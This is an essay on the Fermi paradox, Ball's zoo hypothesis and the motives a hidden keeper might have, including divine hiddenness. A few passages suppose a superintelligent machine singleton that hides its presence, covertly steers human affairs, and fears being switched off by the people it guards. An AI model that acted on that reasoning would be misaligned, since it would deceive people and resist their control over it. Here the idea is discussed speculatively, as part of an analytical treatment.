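# The Zoo Hypothesis and Non-Interference Rules as Models of a Hidden Protector

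## Background: the silent sky and the ways a hidden power could behave

The zoo hypothesis is the claim that advanced civilisations know of humanity and deliberately keep it unaware of them. The astronomer John Ball proposed it in 1973 as one answer to the old puzzle of why nobody has found a sign of anyone else in a Galaxy that is ancient and full of planets. A keeper is whoever maintains such a zoo, whatever the motive. A guardian is a keeper that aims to benefit those it keeps. It might be a civilisation or an artificial superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human mind.

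### Fermi's question

In the summer of 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi was having lunch at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, with Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. Apparently out of nowhere, he asked where everybody was. The others laughed because they understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials. Decades later, Eric Jones collected letters from the three companions in *Where Is Everybody?* They remembered the wording of the question slightly differently. A New Yorker cartoon about flying saucers and missing trash cans, which the men had discussed on the walk to lunch, helped Jones settle on the year.

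What Fermi meant by it is disputed. Robert Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, argues that Fermi doubted interstellar travel, not the existence of aliens, and that the phrase "Fermi paradox" dates from 1977 and belongs to an argument other people made. The letters support him only in part. York remembered Fermi working through the odds of Earth-like planets, life, humans and high technology, and concluding that visitors should have come long ago and many times over, which is very close to the modern puzzle. Gray's excerpt from York's letter begins just after this, with Fermi's guesses that interstellar flight is impossible, or never worth the effort, or that civilisations die too soon. York called this part hazy and told Jones to discount it.

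The puzzle remains despite the dispute over its name. *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), a reply to Gray, treats the infeasibility of travel as just one possible solution to the wider problem of why we can detect no other intelligent species, whether or not any of them travel. The physicist and novelist David Brin called this wider problem the Great Silence.

### Why the silence is puzzling

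Michael Hart's *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975) starts from an observation he labelled Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now. Hart reasoned that if there were other civilisations in the Galaxy, they would eventually have achieved space travel and settled the Galaxy, much as people settled the Earth. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist.

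Hart knew that this conclusion was too quick, and he spends most of his article arguing against four other explanations: travel between stars is infeasible, the aliens have chosen not to come, they have not had time to come, or they came and did not stay.

Hart assessed whether interstellar travel was feasible by considering a ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light. It would take 88 years to reach Sirius, which is a long time for one crew unless they sleep through the trip or their grandchildren complete it. If the ship used nuclear fusion and only a third of the energy went into motion, it would have to set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel to speed up and slow down again, an amount Hart considered modest.

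To estimate how long settlement would take, Hart imagined expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within about 20 light years, whose colonies then send out expeditions of their own. If nobody pauses between trips, the frontier is a sphere that grows at a tenth of light speed and covers most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. Pauses as long as the voyages would roughly double that. Retellings often attach the 650,000 years to robotic probes, but Hart was writing about settlers and mentioned robots only in passing. Gray recounts that Frank Tipler replaced the settlers with self-replicating machines in 1980. Tipler assumed the rockets of his own day and still got a figure under 300 million years. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014) reworked the slow cases and found that even the maximum time for a spacefaring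 species to fill the Galaxy is under a billion years.

All of these are short next to the Galaxy's age of roughly ten billion years. Hart divided that age into units of two million years. The "no time yet" answer works only if the first starfaring species took about 5,000 units to appear and the second, humanity, appeared less than one unit later, which would be quite a coincidence.

Ian Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, makes a similar point using the ages of planets. Rocky planets in the Galaxy are about 7 billion years old on average, while the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. If life is common and technology takes as long to evolve elsewhere as it did here, other technological beings should have an average head start of 2.5 billion years. At Hart's speed, that is enough time to cross the Galaxy about 3,800 times.

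The figure of 2.5 billion years is less certain than it looks. One of Crawford's sources for the planetary ages, *Terrestrial planets across space and time* (Zackrisson, Calissendorff and colleagues, 2016), combined simulations of galaxy formation with a model of how often different kinds of stars have rocky planets. It gives a mean age of 7 billion years, give or take one, for planets of roughly Sun-like stars, but this is an average over the galaxies of the local Universe, not ours alone. An earlier calculation, *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe*, puts the average Earth-like planet at only 1.8 billion years older than the Earth, with an uncertainty of 0.9 billion, and about three quarters of such planets as older than the Earth. The choice of figure hardly matters, because even 0.9 billion years is more than a thousand times Hart's crossing time.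 The weak point is the "if", because we can't infer how often life begins on planets from their ages.

Philipp Spahn and Elmar Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, doubt that there is much to explain. In their model each habitable planet moves at random between four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life, and a "Space Age" in which its inhabitants can send and receive signals between stars. The Earth has been in its Space Age for about 65 years, so each planet has only a narrow window in which to reach us. A planet 300 light years away counts only if somebody there was transmitting between 365 and 300 years ago. With N habitable planets in range, the chance that at least one signal has arrived is

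p = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − P_N),

where Pₙ is the chance that planet n was in its Space Age at some point during its own window. Spahn and Teufl ran the model over a wide range of assumptions, with habitable planets plentiful. The median p stayed under 0.42, and it fell under 0.06 when they assumed that planets generally need about 4.5 billion years to get as far as the Earth has. On that last assumption silence is just what one should expect.

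In this model, though, life evolves separately on each planet, and nobody settles a second world. The model therefore explains well why we have heard nothing, but it does little to answer Hart's question of why nobody is here.

Cheap automation strengthens Hart's argument. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that once AI systems can design, build, launch and repair probes on their own, the cost of a probe may fall so far that the absence of even a few quiet ones becomes hard to explain. The paper allows four possibilities: no old civilisation of this kind arose close enough to reach us; such civilisations spread very thinly; their probes are here but our instruments cannot detect them; or universal social and ethical constraints prevent even quiet probes. It rates the first as the cleanest explanation because it needs no secrecy and no restraint across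 many independent civilisations, both of which the zoo hypothesis relies on heavily.

Hart also included Ball's proposal among the explanations from choice, and he rejected that whole group for two reasons. First, a motive for staying away explains Fact A only if it holds for every civilisation at every stage of its history. Second, he wrote that nobody had ever suggested a scientific procedure for testing the zoo hypothesis or any of the others, so accepting one would mean abandoning a scientific approach to the question.

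### What "far more powerful" means

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilisations by their energy use, which gives a way to describe how strong a keeper might be. Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) gives his original figures. A Type I civilisation uses about 4 × 10¹² watts, close to the level Earth had reached at the time, though writers now usually treat Type I as the planetary type. Type II harnesses the output of its own star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Type III has energy on the scale of its galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts.

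The other term is *singleton*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain. A world government could be a singleton, and so could a friendly superintelligent machine if nothing else were strong enough to thwart it. But a world government would not qualify if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach of the Earth. Many separate agents could also form a singleton if they all followed and enforced the same moral code.

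A civilisation's energy use does not determine whether it is a singleton. A Type II civilisation is enormously strong, but it is not a singleton if it has a Type II neighbour. A machine that governed one planet, with nobody else in reach, would be a singleton even if it used very little energy.

### Four policies and one asteroid

After finding a weaker society, such a power could do one of four things. It could abstain, watching the society without changing anything in it. It could shield the society, stopping outside threats or visitors while leaving internal events alone. It could guide the society covertly, changing events within it while hiding its role. Or it could help openly, with its existence and actions known.

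Suppose the inhabitants of a planet have telescopes and early rockets. An asteroid ten kilometres wide will hit the planet in thirty years. The keeper has noticed it, but none of the inhabitants have.

If the keeper abstains, the inhabitants see only a rock following the laws of motion. They may spot it in time to deflect it themselves, or they may spot it six months before impact and be unable to stop it. Either way, nothing in their records would give any survivors reason to suspect that someone watched and did not intervene.

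If the keeper shields the inhabitants, a small push is enough. Changing the asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second thirty years before the impact shifts it by more than 9,000 kilometres by the day it would have hit (on a straight-line estimate that ignores the details of orbits), which is enough to miss a planet the size of the Earth. If the push comes before anyone has catalogued the asteroid, the inhabitants see a close approach or nothing. If it comes afterwards, their astronomers see a small drift that gravity does not explain. They will look for a natural cause, such as escaping gas, and may well believe they have found one. Crawford grants that beings who were deliberately hiding might disguise their activities as natural phenomena.

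Under covert guidance, the keeper influences events on the planet instead of moving the asteroid. It keeps a survey telescope from losing its funding and causes a software fault that sends an old image back for a second look, and a student notices the moving dot. The inhabitants think the discovery was luck. After a frantic decade of engineering they succeed, and they will wrongly teach their children that they did it alone.

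If the keeper helps openly, it announces itself, shows the threatened people the asteroid's orbit, and either moves the asteroid or gives them the means to move it. They can refuse the help or ask questions, including why the keeper never came before. However their society develops afterwards, they will know they have a stronger neighbour.

From the ground, three of these four can look exactly like an empty universe. A close miss could be shielding or chance, and a discovery made just in time looks the same whether or not a keeper arranged it. Only open help is unmistakable, so a society that sees no helper can rule out open help but little else.

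Shielding and covert guidance differ in where the keeper acts, regardless of how much changes as a result. Moving the asteroid alters the planet's future more than almost any interference with a telescope budget could. The distinction matters when the danger comes from within the civilization. If the inhabitants are thirty years from a nuclear war instead of an impact, a keeper that only shields has no external threat to deflect. It must let the war happen, begin guiding the inhabitants covertly, or reveal itself.

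### No evidence, and why the models are still useful

There is no evidence that any such power exists. The silence fits an empty Galaxy at least as well, so it is not evidence for a hidden power. Crawford finds no persuasive evidence that reported unidentified objects in the sky are the work of extraterrestrials, and no logical reason to connect the two. The search has barely begun, and Wright and colleagues judge that the signal searches so far give only very weak evidence against other communicating civilisations in the Milky Way. But they also warn against an "aliens of the gaps" habit of attributing every unexplained observation to very advanced aliens. Such a claim may be impossible to disprove, and the habit is even more tempting if the supposed keeper hides on purpose.

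The models are useful in another way, even if no hidden power exists. Anyone using them has to specify how many parties would have to agree to hide, what they would have to conceal, and for how long. The models also raise the question of whether a power that could stop an asteroid may let it fall, or may stop it and never say so.

A hidden protector need not be alien. Bostrom observed that a superintelligent machine ruling as a singleton could make its presence "virtually undetectable" in daily life while enforcing a few background conditions such as security, and the physicist Max Tegmark has described a similar scenario called "protector god". The four policies apply a little differently to such a machine. "Outside" has a plain meaning for a civilisation watching from another star, but most of the dangers worth guarding against for a machine that people built on Earth (wars, engineered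 diseases, a rival machine) would start among the people it was guarding. Shielding would therefore cover little more than asteroids, and most of the machine's secret protection would have to be covert guidance.

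## Ball's zoo hypothesis and its variants

In his short article *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), the radio astronomer John Ball proposed that other civilisations are avoiding us on purpose. Many people interested in such civilisations assumed the opposite, that they were trying to talk to us.

### The argument of 1973

Ball assumed that life emerges wherever conditions are right, and that conditions are right in many places. Intelligent life might then be "almost ubiquitous".

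Ball also thought that very few civilisations would be at our stage. In *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, a 1985 conference paper that he was still revising in 2004, he estimated that only about one star in ten million is within a thousand years of the Sun's age. That fraction is roughly a thousand years divided by the ten billion years over which the Galaxy has been making stars. If technology takes about as long to develop elsewhere as it did here, nearly every other civilisation is either too young to have radio or much older than ours.

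Ball's next premise, which Felton (2022) quotes in *The Laboratory Hypothesis*, comes from history on Earth, where societies with weaker technology tend to be destroyed, tamed or assimilated. Ball infers that we only need to consider the most advanced civilisations, because they will be "in some sense, in control of the universe".

Ball's last premise is that the strong sometimes hold back. People set aside wilderness areas, sanctuaries and zoos, and the perfect zoo would be one whose animals never interact with their keepers and don't know they have any. If the civilisations in control have put us in a zoo like that, we should expect silence. Ball predicted that we will never find them, because they don't want to be found and have the technology to prevent it.

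Ball based his premise about control on how strong societies have treated weak ones, which they mostly did not leave alone. He based his premise about restraint on nature reserves, which are an exception, and his argument doesn't explain why we should be one too. Our existence rules out a conquest of the Earth long ago, because we wouldn't be here if that had happened, but it doesn't rule out that nobody ever came.

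The perfect zoo also demands more of its keepers than the reserves we know of. A ranger who leaves the elephants alone doesn't usually hide the road, and an elephant at the fence can see the farm on the other side. Ball's keepers have to leave us alone and also keep us from noticing them, or anything they have built, anywhere we can look. Respect for wildlife explains why they would leave us alone much better than it explains why they would hide.

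Ball called his own conclusion "pessimistic and psychologically unpleasant", according to Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" VIII*. He would have preferred to believe that extraterrestrials want to talk to us, or would if they knew about us, but he added that unpleasant hypotheses have often turned out to be correct.

Ball liked the laboratory hypothesis even less. It says that we are the subjects of an experiment, and that the experimenters don't speak to us because that would spoil the results. Felton reports that Ball called this "morbid and grotesque". He also put it outside science because it leads nowhere, makes no predictions and calls its own premises into question. We wonder about hidden aliens only because astronomers have found that the Galaxy is old, large and apparently silent. If somebody is running the Earth as a laboratory, they may have arranged what our instruments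 show, and then we have no good reason to believe the astronomy that led us to the hypothesis.

### Ten answers to one question

Ball (1985), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, placed the zoo hypothesis on a scale of ten possible answers to the question of where everybody is.

| | Ball's category | His comment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are no other civilisations, or we are the most advanced | Unlikely, because nothing seems to make us special |
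| 2 | Others exist, but they are primitive and don't know we are here | Underestimates them |
| 3 | Others are at about our level and suspect we might be here | Underestimates them; he called it the "Mirror View" |
| 4 | Others know we are here and would like to talk, if they could get our attention | Underestimates them |
| 5 | Others know we are here and don't care | Likely, but very unpopular |
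| 6 | A few of their scientists are discreetly studying us | The zoo hypothesis |
| 7 | They are studying us in some detail, but inconspicuously | The zoo hypothesis |
| 8 | They are studying us and occasionally dabbling in our affairs | Outside science |
| 9 | We are an experiment in their laboratory | Outside science |
| 10 | A supernatural god exists, omnipotent and omniscient | Outside science |

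Categories 2 to 4 were the popular ones among radio astronomers, but Ball thought they were wrong because the Earth is conspicuous. He reasoned that we will catalogue the Galaxy's living worlds as soon as we can, so an older civilisation has surely done it already, and we would know if it had chosen to announce itself.

By 1985 Ball had become more sympathetic to categories 6 and 7. He cited an argument by the scientists Thomas Kuiper and Mark Morris that full contact with a superior civilisation would end our own development, because it could teach us whatever we were about to discover. Ball said he would rather do research than be a pupil forever.

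The revised version settles on category 6, which Ball illustrated with army ants. The biologist E. O. Wilson knows and cares about them, but Bill Clinton doesn't. In the same way, a few alien scientists might study the Earth while everyone else in their civilisation has never heard of it. This is more modest than the zoo of 1973, but it explains less. If most of the civilisation doesn't know about us, that majority isn't hiding from us, and we still need a reason why we can't see it. Ball noted that a civilisation would hide from us only if it cared about us. If it doesn't care, his only other explanation was that we are not yet clever enough to notice it. Category 6 therefore adds a few discreet scientists but otherwise depends on the same explanation as category 5.

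Ball drew the boundary of science between 7 and 8 because, he wrote, interference in our affairs by advanced civilisations would make the results of our experiments and observations suspect, along with everything we have concluded from them. He added that calling a hypothesis unscientific is very different from calling it wrong.

The boundary is in roughly the right place for the laboratory, but it is too crude for dabbling. Suppose a hidden power stops a war by delaying a general's train. Historians will misunderstand why the war didn't happen, but the electron's charge is unchanged and physicists will still measure it correctly. Dabbling undermines science only where it affects the measurements. By the same test, some of the keepers in category 7 are less harmless than Ball supposed. A keeper that hides by keeping its distance doesn't affect our data, but one that erases radio signals on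 their way to our telescopes corrupts our astronomy without touching anything on Earth. The extreme case is the planetarium hypothesis, in which the whole sky is an illusion made for us.

Ball's scale has no category for shielding. Someone who deflected an asteroid and did nothing else would be doing more than studying us, but "dabbling in our affairs" hardly describes it. Covert guidance fits easily into category 8. A guardian that shields or guides us is therefore at or beyond the limit of what Ball was willing to treat as science, and the only kind he clearly allowed for is one that does not intervene.

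### What the keepers do in other versions

Ball named the hypothesis, but he was not the first to have the idea. According to Centauri Dreams' *Life Elsewhere?* (2024), it goes back at least to Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937), in which intelligent races, like Ball's keepers, observe younger civilisations without interfering.

In 1975, David Viewing focused more on the place than on the people. Crawford quotes his suggestion that the Earth occupies "a volume of space that has been artificially preserved in a 'natural' state". Preserving a volume of space requires keeping other travellers from settling in it, so Viewing's keeper must do some shielding, at least against visitors. The phrase doesn't imply that the keeper would stop an asteroid, since asteroids are natural.

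In 1983 David Brin discussed several kinds of quarantine. Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024) describes three of them. The keepers might be waiting until we are mature enough to join a galactic club. They might leave all young worlds fallow while the species on them develop. Or they might be isolating us because we are a danger to everyone else, though such a danger is hard to imagine at present. Unlike Ball's zoo, the wait for maturity is supposed to end. Crawford suggests that "nursery hypothesis" would be a better name for Brin's version.

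Two more versions followed, James Deardorff's embargo in 1986 and Martyn Fogg's interdict in 1987. Under the embargo, the visitors withhold open contact but deliberately let through hints that scientists will not find credible, so that the public gets used to the idea slowly. This is a form of covert guidance of what people believe. Fogg's interdict is closer to Viewing's preserve. In his account, civilisations filled the Galaxy very early and later agreed to put planets with life off limits. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, groups the interdict with Ball's zoo as "solipsist" solutions, meaning that they deny the starting observation that aliens are absent. The aliens only seem absent because a uniform policy forbids contact with newcomers.

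Few of these keepers are clearly guardians. *Aliens on Earth. Are reports of close encounters correct?* (2012) points out that the observers in all of Ball's variants are something like scientists, and that they want knowledge. It adds that the word "zoo" instead suggests members of the public who come to look at us for fun. A scientist who wants to see how a species develops may also want to see how it dies. Ball did not claim that his keepers were kind, either. He wrote that if someone could squash us like a bug and hasn't, we can infer only that we are worth more to them alive, or that we aren't much of a nuisance. The nursery version comes nearest to protecting us for our own sake, because people generally run nurseries for the benefit of the children.

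### Can silence support the hypothesis?

Ball called his hypothesis "falsifiable, but not, in principle, confirmable by future observations". A signal from a civilisation that wanted to talk would refute both his hypothesis and the claim that we are alone, so we can't use his test to decide between them. If we caught the keepers watching us, we would have shown that they can't hide as well as Ball said, but that he was right about nearly everything else.

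Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, split the zoo hypothesis into a testable and an untestable form. In the testable form, alien probes are nearby and not deliberately concealed, but we haven't noticed them because space is so large. In the untestable form, a superior civilisation is hiding on purpose. Because we could attribute any ability to such a civilisation, they compare belief in it to a faith-based system and set this form aside.

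Their formula for the testable form shows what goes wrong with the other one. Let *x* be the share of some region that we have searched sharply enough to see a probe, and suppose we began by thinking it equally likely that the region does or does not contain one. If we have found nothing, the probability that the region is empty is

1 / (2 − *x*).

Before the search, the probability that the region contains no probe is one half. It rises to two thirds when we have searched half of the region without finding one, and to certainty when we have searched it all. But if our instruments are too coarse to see a probe, the probability stays at one half however long we look. The same is true if the keeper can always hide from our instruments.

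Silence can still support the zoo hypothesis, because it counts against a third possibility, that the Galaxy has talkative civilisations. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident in talkative civilisations, 40% confident that the Galaxy is empty and 10% confident in the zoo (the numbers are invented). She thinks that if there were talkative civilisations, there would be a one in five chance of hearing nothing by now. Silence is certain on the other two views. After hearing nothing, she should lower talkative civilisations to about 17%, and raise the empty Galaxy to about 67% and the zoo to about 17%. An empty Galaxy is still four times as likely as the zoo, just as it was at the start. If further searches rule out talkative civilisations altogether, the zoo will reach 20%, and more silence won't raise it further.

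Ball was right if "confirm" means showing that we are in a zoo and not in an empty Galaxy, but silence can still favour the zoo hypothesis over rivals that predict detectable civilizations. Finding that life is common, as Ball assumed, could also support it indirectly by making an empty Galaxy somewhat less plausible, although technology could still be rare.

Ball's pessimism about confirmation also depends on the keepers never wanting us to find them. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (de Magalhães, 2015) treats their silence as a choice they might reverse if we asked, and so proposes sending them an invitation. A reply would settle whether the keepers exist, but we would learn little from silence, because we would expect it from both Ball's keepers and an empty Galaxy.

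### "The zoo hypothesis or nothing"

Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024), in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations*, apply this kind of elimination to the whole list of proposed solutions and conclude that only two survive. Either technological civilisations are extremely rare or absent in the Galaxy, or they exist and are deliberately hiding from us. They call this choice "the Zoo Hypothesis or nothing", and think that with enough exploration we may be able to tell which is true within half a century.

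According to Centauri Dreams, Crawford and Schulze-Makuch have serious doubts about the zoo hypothesis but put it forward because they find the other solutions even worse. Its main attraction is that a rule reserving living planets would explain both why we hear nothing and why nobody settled the Earth during the billions of years when it had oceans but no intelligent inhabitants. A reluctance to transmit by radio would explain only the silence.

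The non-interference rule has to be very old to explain why the Earth was still unoccupied when humans appeared. The astrophysicist Amri Wandel has suggested that the keepers might care only about technological societies, in which case they would need to hide for just a few thousand years, or even a few hundred. That makes the secret much easier to keep, but it leaves the unoccupied Earth unexplained, and that was the better half of the explanation.

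The choice between two answers may also be too narrow. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) gives three, counting separately the possibility that civilisations arise but never last long enough to reach us. It notes that this explanation works only if all of them are short-lived. The two answers also leave out beings who know about us and don't care, since they are neither absent nor hiding. This is Ball's category 5, which he thought likely. One could reply that indifferent beings would have no reason to cover their tracks. Crawford thinks it likely that we would instantly recognise many alien activities as artificial, and that some, such as colonising planets in our own solar system, would be impossible to miss. This reply is convincing if they live on planets and build things we would recognise, but Ball doubted that they do. He compared an Earth-like planet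 to an empty eggshell, a good place for an advanced civilisation to have come from but not to stay.

Crawford is more critical of the zoo hypothesis in his 2026 paper. He still considers it the most plausible way to reconcile common civilisations with the lack of evidence for them, but he now adds that it also fits badly with common civilisations, because there seems to be no reason why many of them would all follow the same rules. He calculates that, on the most optimistic assumptions, one new civilisation appears every year and about ten billion have existed so far. Every one able to reach us would have had to follow the non-interference rule. This condition is known as uniformity of motive, and Hart had already objected to it. Crawford concludes that the optimistic assumptions are probably wrong and that technological civilisations are rare.

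If he is right, the zoo hypothesis is most believable with very few keepers, or only one. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* reaches a similar conclusion. In the parts of its model where the zoo hypothesis applies, the Earth lies in a zone controlled by a single civilisation, and some of the usual objections are weaker. Its author suspects that the hypothesis is unpopular partly because it offends human dignity. Ball's 1973 argument also requires only that someone be in control, which can be a single civilisation even in a Galaxy where simpler life is everywhere.

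## Why a superior intelligence might hide

Ball's comparison with nature reserves suggests why a keeper might leave us alone, but not why it would hide. Writers on extraterrestrial intelligence have proposed several motives that might explain both behaviors. These motives differ in when the hiding should end, whether the keeper may secretly rescue the people it watches, and who benefits.

Guesses about motive deserve some suspicion. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, complain that many discussions of contact assume a single scenario drawn from the author's own hopes and fears. Someone who hopes for a wise, older civilization will easily think of kind reasons for its silence.

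### A culture worth leaving alone

Kuiper and Morris (1977), in *Searching for Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, thought starships as fast as Hart's were feasible, and concluded that the Galaxy is either essentially empty of technological civilisations or extensively colonised. If it is colonised, the colonists must have some reason not to talk to us. One possible reason is that full contact would "abort" our development, a warning Ball took from Kuiper and Morris. Contact could also deprive the colonists of ideas they haven't had, because a culture that had absorbed their knowledge would mostly repeat it instead of developing its own.

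Suppose each independent civilisation has a one in five chance of finding some valuable idea (the number is invented). With ten civilisations, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If all ten have copied the same way of thinking, they will tend to find or miss the same ideas, and the chance falls towards 20%.

It is less clear what we could offer a keeper. Ball thought that advanced civilisations already know almost everything, and physics is presumably the same everywhere, so a keeper would lose little if our physicists stopped their research. The things it couldn't get elsewhere are products of our particular history, such as our languages, music and ways of organising a society.

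A keeper that values us for our new ideas should hide until we have few left to offer, or until we could meet it and still keep our own ideas. It has good reason to deflect an asteroid, because an extinct culture produces no new ideas. Covert guidance is riskier, since a keeper that plants ideas will later collect them and mistake them for ours. Our benefit from its protection would be only a side effect, and the keeper would have no reason to prefer a happy culture to an equally inventive miserable one.

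In *The transcension hypothesis*, John Smart (2012) applies a similar idea to all civilisations. He proposes that advanced civilisations retreat into ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms of computing, end up in something like a black hole, and eventually merge with one another. Conversation between stars is very slow, so the only practical way for civilisations to communicate before they retreat is to send a message or a probe without waiting for an answer. Smart argues that this may make the receivers more alike, leaving less variety for the merger. Advanced civilisations might therefore come to regard one-way messages and probes as unethical.

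On this view, hiding ends with the merger, and the benefit goes to civilisations as a whole. Rescue is an awkward case because secretly deflecting an asteroid would preserve variety, which is the rule's purpose, but a ban on probes would also forbid the probe used to deflect it.

Smart's proposal also gives weak support to the idea of a guardian, because it explains most of the silence by saying that civilisations leave. It predicts that a civilisation's stray radio signals will reliably stop as it transcends, and that planets with signs of life will be scarcer in the inner part of the Galaxy's habitable zone, where the older civilisations arose. Astronomers could look for both patterns, but finding them would be evidence that civilisations leave, not that anyone had stayed behind to look after us.

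### Collapse and the perpetual pupil

A keeper might also stay silent for our sake. Contact could destroy our culture, or it could leave us intact but with nothing to do except learn what others already know.

Ball accepted that contact between cultures often destroys the weaker one, but he saw little danger of this in our case. He reasoned that two cultures must be at similar stages of development to exchange ideas, and there may be nobody in the Galaxy close enough to our stage. This is hard to reconcile with his other worry, that we would become perpetual pupils. If the gap is too wide for an exchange of ideas, a more advanced culture couldn't teach us much either. Ball could reply that a teacher can simplify lessons, but simplified lessons could also do the damage he thought unlikely.

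His preference for research over lessons has another difficulty. He defined research as discovering something "unknown to anyone else", so if older civilisations exist and know almost everything, nobody on Earth has been doing much research. By hiding, they preserve only our mistaken belief that we got there first and the effort that this belief inspires.

If a keeper fears that teaching us would stop us from making our own discoveries, it has a much better reason to withhold its knowledge than to hide its existence, because it could announce itself and refuse to teach. An interview on Centauri Dreams raises the question of whether people would still strive for new discoveries if an "Encyclopedia Galactica", holding the knowledge of billion-year-old civilisations, arrived from the sky. Knowing that such an encyclopedia existed but that we couldn't read it might discourage some scientists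 and spur on others.

A superior intelligence might hide because news of its existence could make our society collapse, or because we might learn from it instead of making our own discoveries. The first reason should no longer apply once our society is sturdy enough to survive the news, but the second may always apply, because the intelligence can keep learning as fast as we do and so always have more to teach us. Secret rescue is compatible with both concerns, provided that the intelligence doesn't make our discoveries for us, for example by slipping the cure for a plague into a chemist's notes.

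### Undisturbed observation

Nielsen (2015) argues in *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* that any civilisation able to observe us must have developed something like science, and with it rules for observing under controlled conditions. It could also be patient. For a civilisation a million years old, the ten thousand years of human civilisation are 1% of its history. The equivalent for us is a hundred-year project, and some scientific projects running today are older than that.

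A keeper that studies people has a clear reason to hide its existence, not just its knowledge, because people may behave differently if they know they are being studied. The keeper should stay hidden for as long as the study lasts, and it is the one that benefits.

It also gives the keeper a reason not to rescue us. Nielsen imagines that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 ended in nuclear war and that an alien scientist arrived long afterwards, when the radioactivity had faded. The visitor finds the Mariner 2 and Venera 1 probes circling the Sun and infers that the inhabitants had begun to travel between planets. The visitor also finds huge craters joined by the remains of roads and railways, and concludes that great cities stood there and that the inhabitants had nuclear weapons and missiles. An observer who had watched from the beginning would know even more, including why the war started.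 That observer might have preferred a longer record, but if it had secretly stopped the war, the record would no longer show what such a species does when left alone.

### Patience and fear

A lecturer in PSW Science's *The 1,496th Meeting of the Society* imagines an older civilisation near a Sun-like star that has long expected signals from our solar system, which would reveal "a new society ready to enter the community of intelligence". This civilisation is waiting to hear from us rather than hiding. But our radio and television broadcasts have been leaking into space for decades, so any listener within a few dozen light years has had time to notice them and reply. If a protector that close is still waiting for us to be ready, it must be judging our readiness by something other than radio.

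A keeper that hides until we mature should eventually reveal itself, but whether it may rescue us before then depends on what maturity means. If maturing is like growing up, the keeper may protect us in the meantime, as a parent would keep a toddler away from a well. If it means learning not to destroy ourselves, a keeper that secretly prevents a nuclear war will later welcome a species that never learned to prevent one itself. Giving us time to grow up is for our benefit, whereas testing whether we can avoid destroying ourselves mainly protects the civilizations we would join from dangerous newcomers.

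A keeper may also hide out of fear. Dan Werthimer, who searches for extraterrestrial signals at Berkeley, compares sending messages to the stars to shouting in a forest before you know whether there are tigers in it (quoted in NASA Watch's *We just sent a message to try to talk to aliens*). That caution is sensible for a newcomer like us. A civilisation that can watch us unseen and move asteroids has little to fear from us at present, but it might worry that somebody stronger would overhear it, or that we will be dangerous one day.

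A keeper might hide because it sees us as a future threat, but that fear would give it no reason to rescue us from an asteroid, since the impact would remove the threat. Any covert guidance would probably aim to hold us back. The keeper should stay hidden until the danger has passed, which may never happen. A machine guardian built on Earth would have more to fear, at least early on, because the people it protected might be able to switch it off.

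### The motives compared

| Motive | When should hiding end? | May the keeper rescue us secretly? | Who benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping an independent source of knowledge | When we have little new to offer, or could keep our own ideas after contact | Yes, if it adds no ideas of its own | The keeper |
| Preventing cultural collapse | When we could survive the news | Yes | The kept |
| Not making us perpetual pupils | When we catch up, which may be never | Yes, if it doesn't make our discoveries for us | The kept |
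| Observing without disturbance | When the study ends | No | The keeper |
| Waiting for maturity | When we are mature | Yes if maturity is growth, no if it is a test we must pass alone | The kept, their future neighbours, or both |
| Avoiding risk to the keeper | When the danger has passed, if ever | It has no reason to | The keeper |
| Keeping civilisations different | When they merge | In principle, but a ban on probes might prevent it | Civilisations as a whole |

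A keeper could have several of these motives at once, and they may conflict. If an asteroid were about to hit Earth, a keeper that both studied us and cared about us would have to choose between saving our lives and keeping its data free of interference.

### The hidden God

Religious thinkers faced the problem of a silent protector long before astronomers did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hiddenness of God* notes that ancient Hebrew writers lamented God's failure to appear. Philosophers now debate whether a good God could have a reason to leave people unsure that he exists.

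According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Hiddenness Argument against God's Existence*, the philosopher John Hick held that people start out morally unfinished and have to develop virtue through their own efforts, which requires what he called "epistemic distance" from God. *A Modern Irenaean Theodicy* describes this distance as an ambiguous world, one that doesn't impose the fact of God's existence on anyone. In a passage quoted in Peped's *Evaluating Hick's idea of Epistemic Distance*, Hick also wrote that if God had made us unable not to love him, there would be something "inauthentic" about our love. But God could let people see him without forcing them to love him, just as we can meet someone and not like them.

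*Divine Hiddenness and Inculpable Ignorance* (Lovering, 2004) sets out Michael Murray's argument that God has to hide to leave people free. Murray holds that a person's character has moral significance only if she forms it herself, by choosing freely between good and evil. If God's existence were obvious, the prospect of eternal bliss for obeying and eternal damnation for disobeying would be too. At least some people would then be unable to reasonably choose evil, much as someone with a mugger's gun in his back can't reasonably keep his wallet. They would behave well without having freely chosen to.

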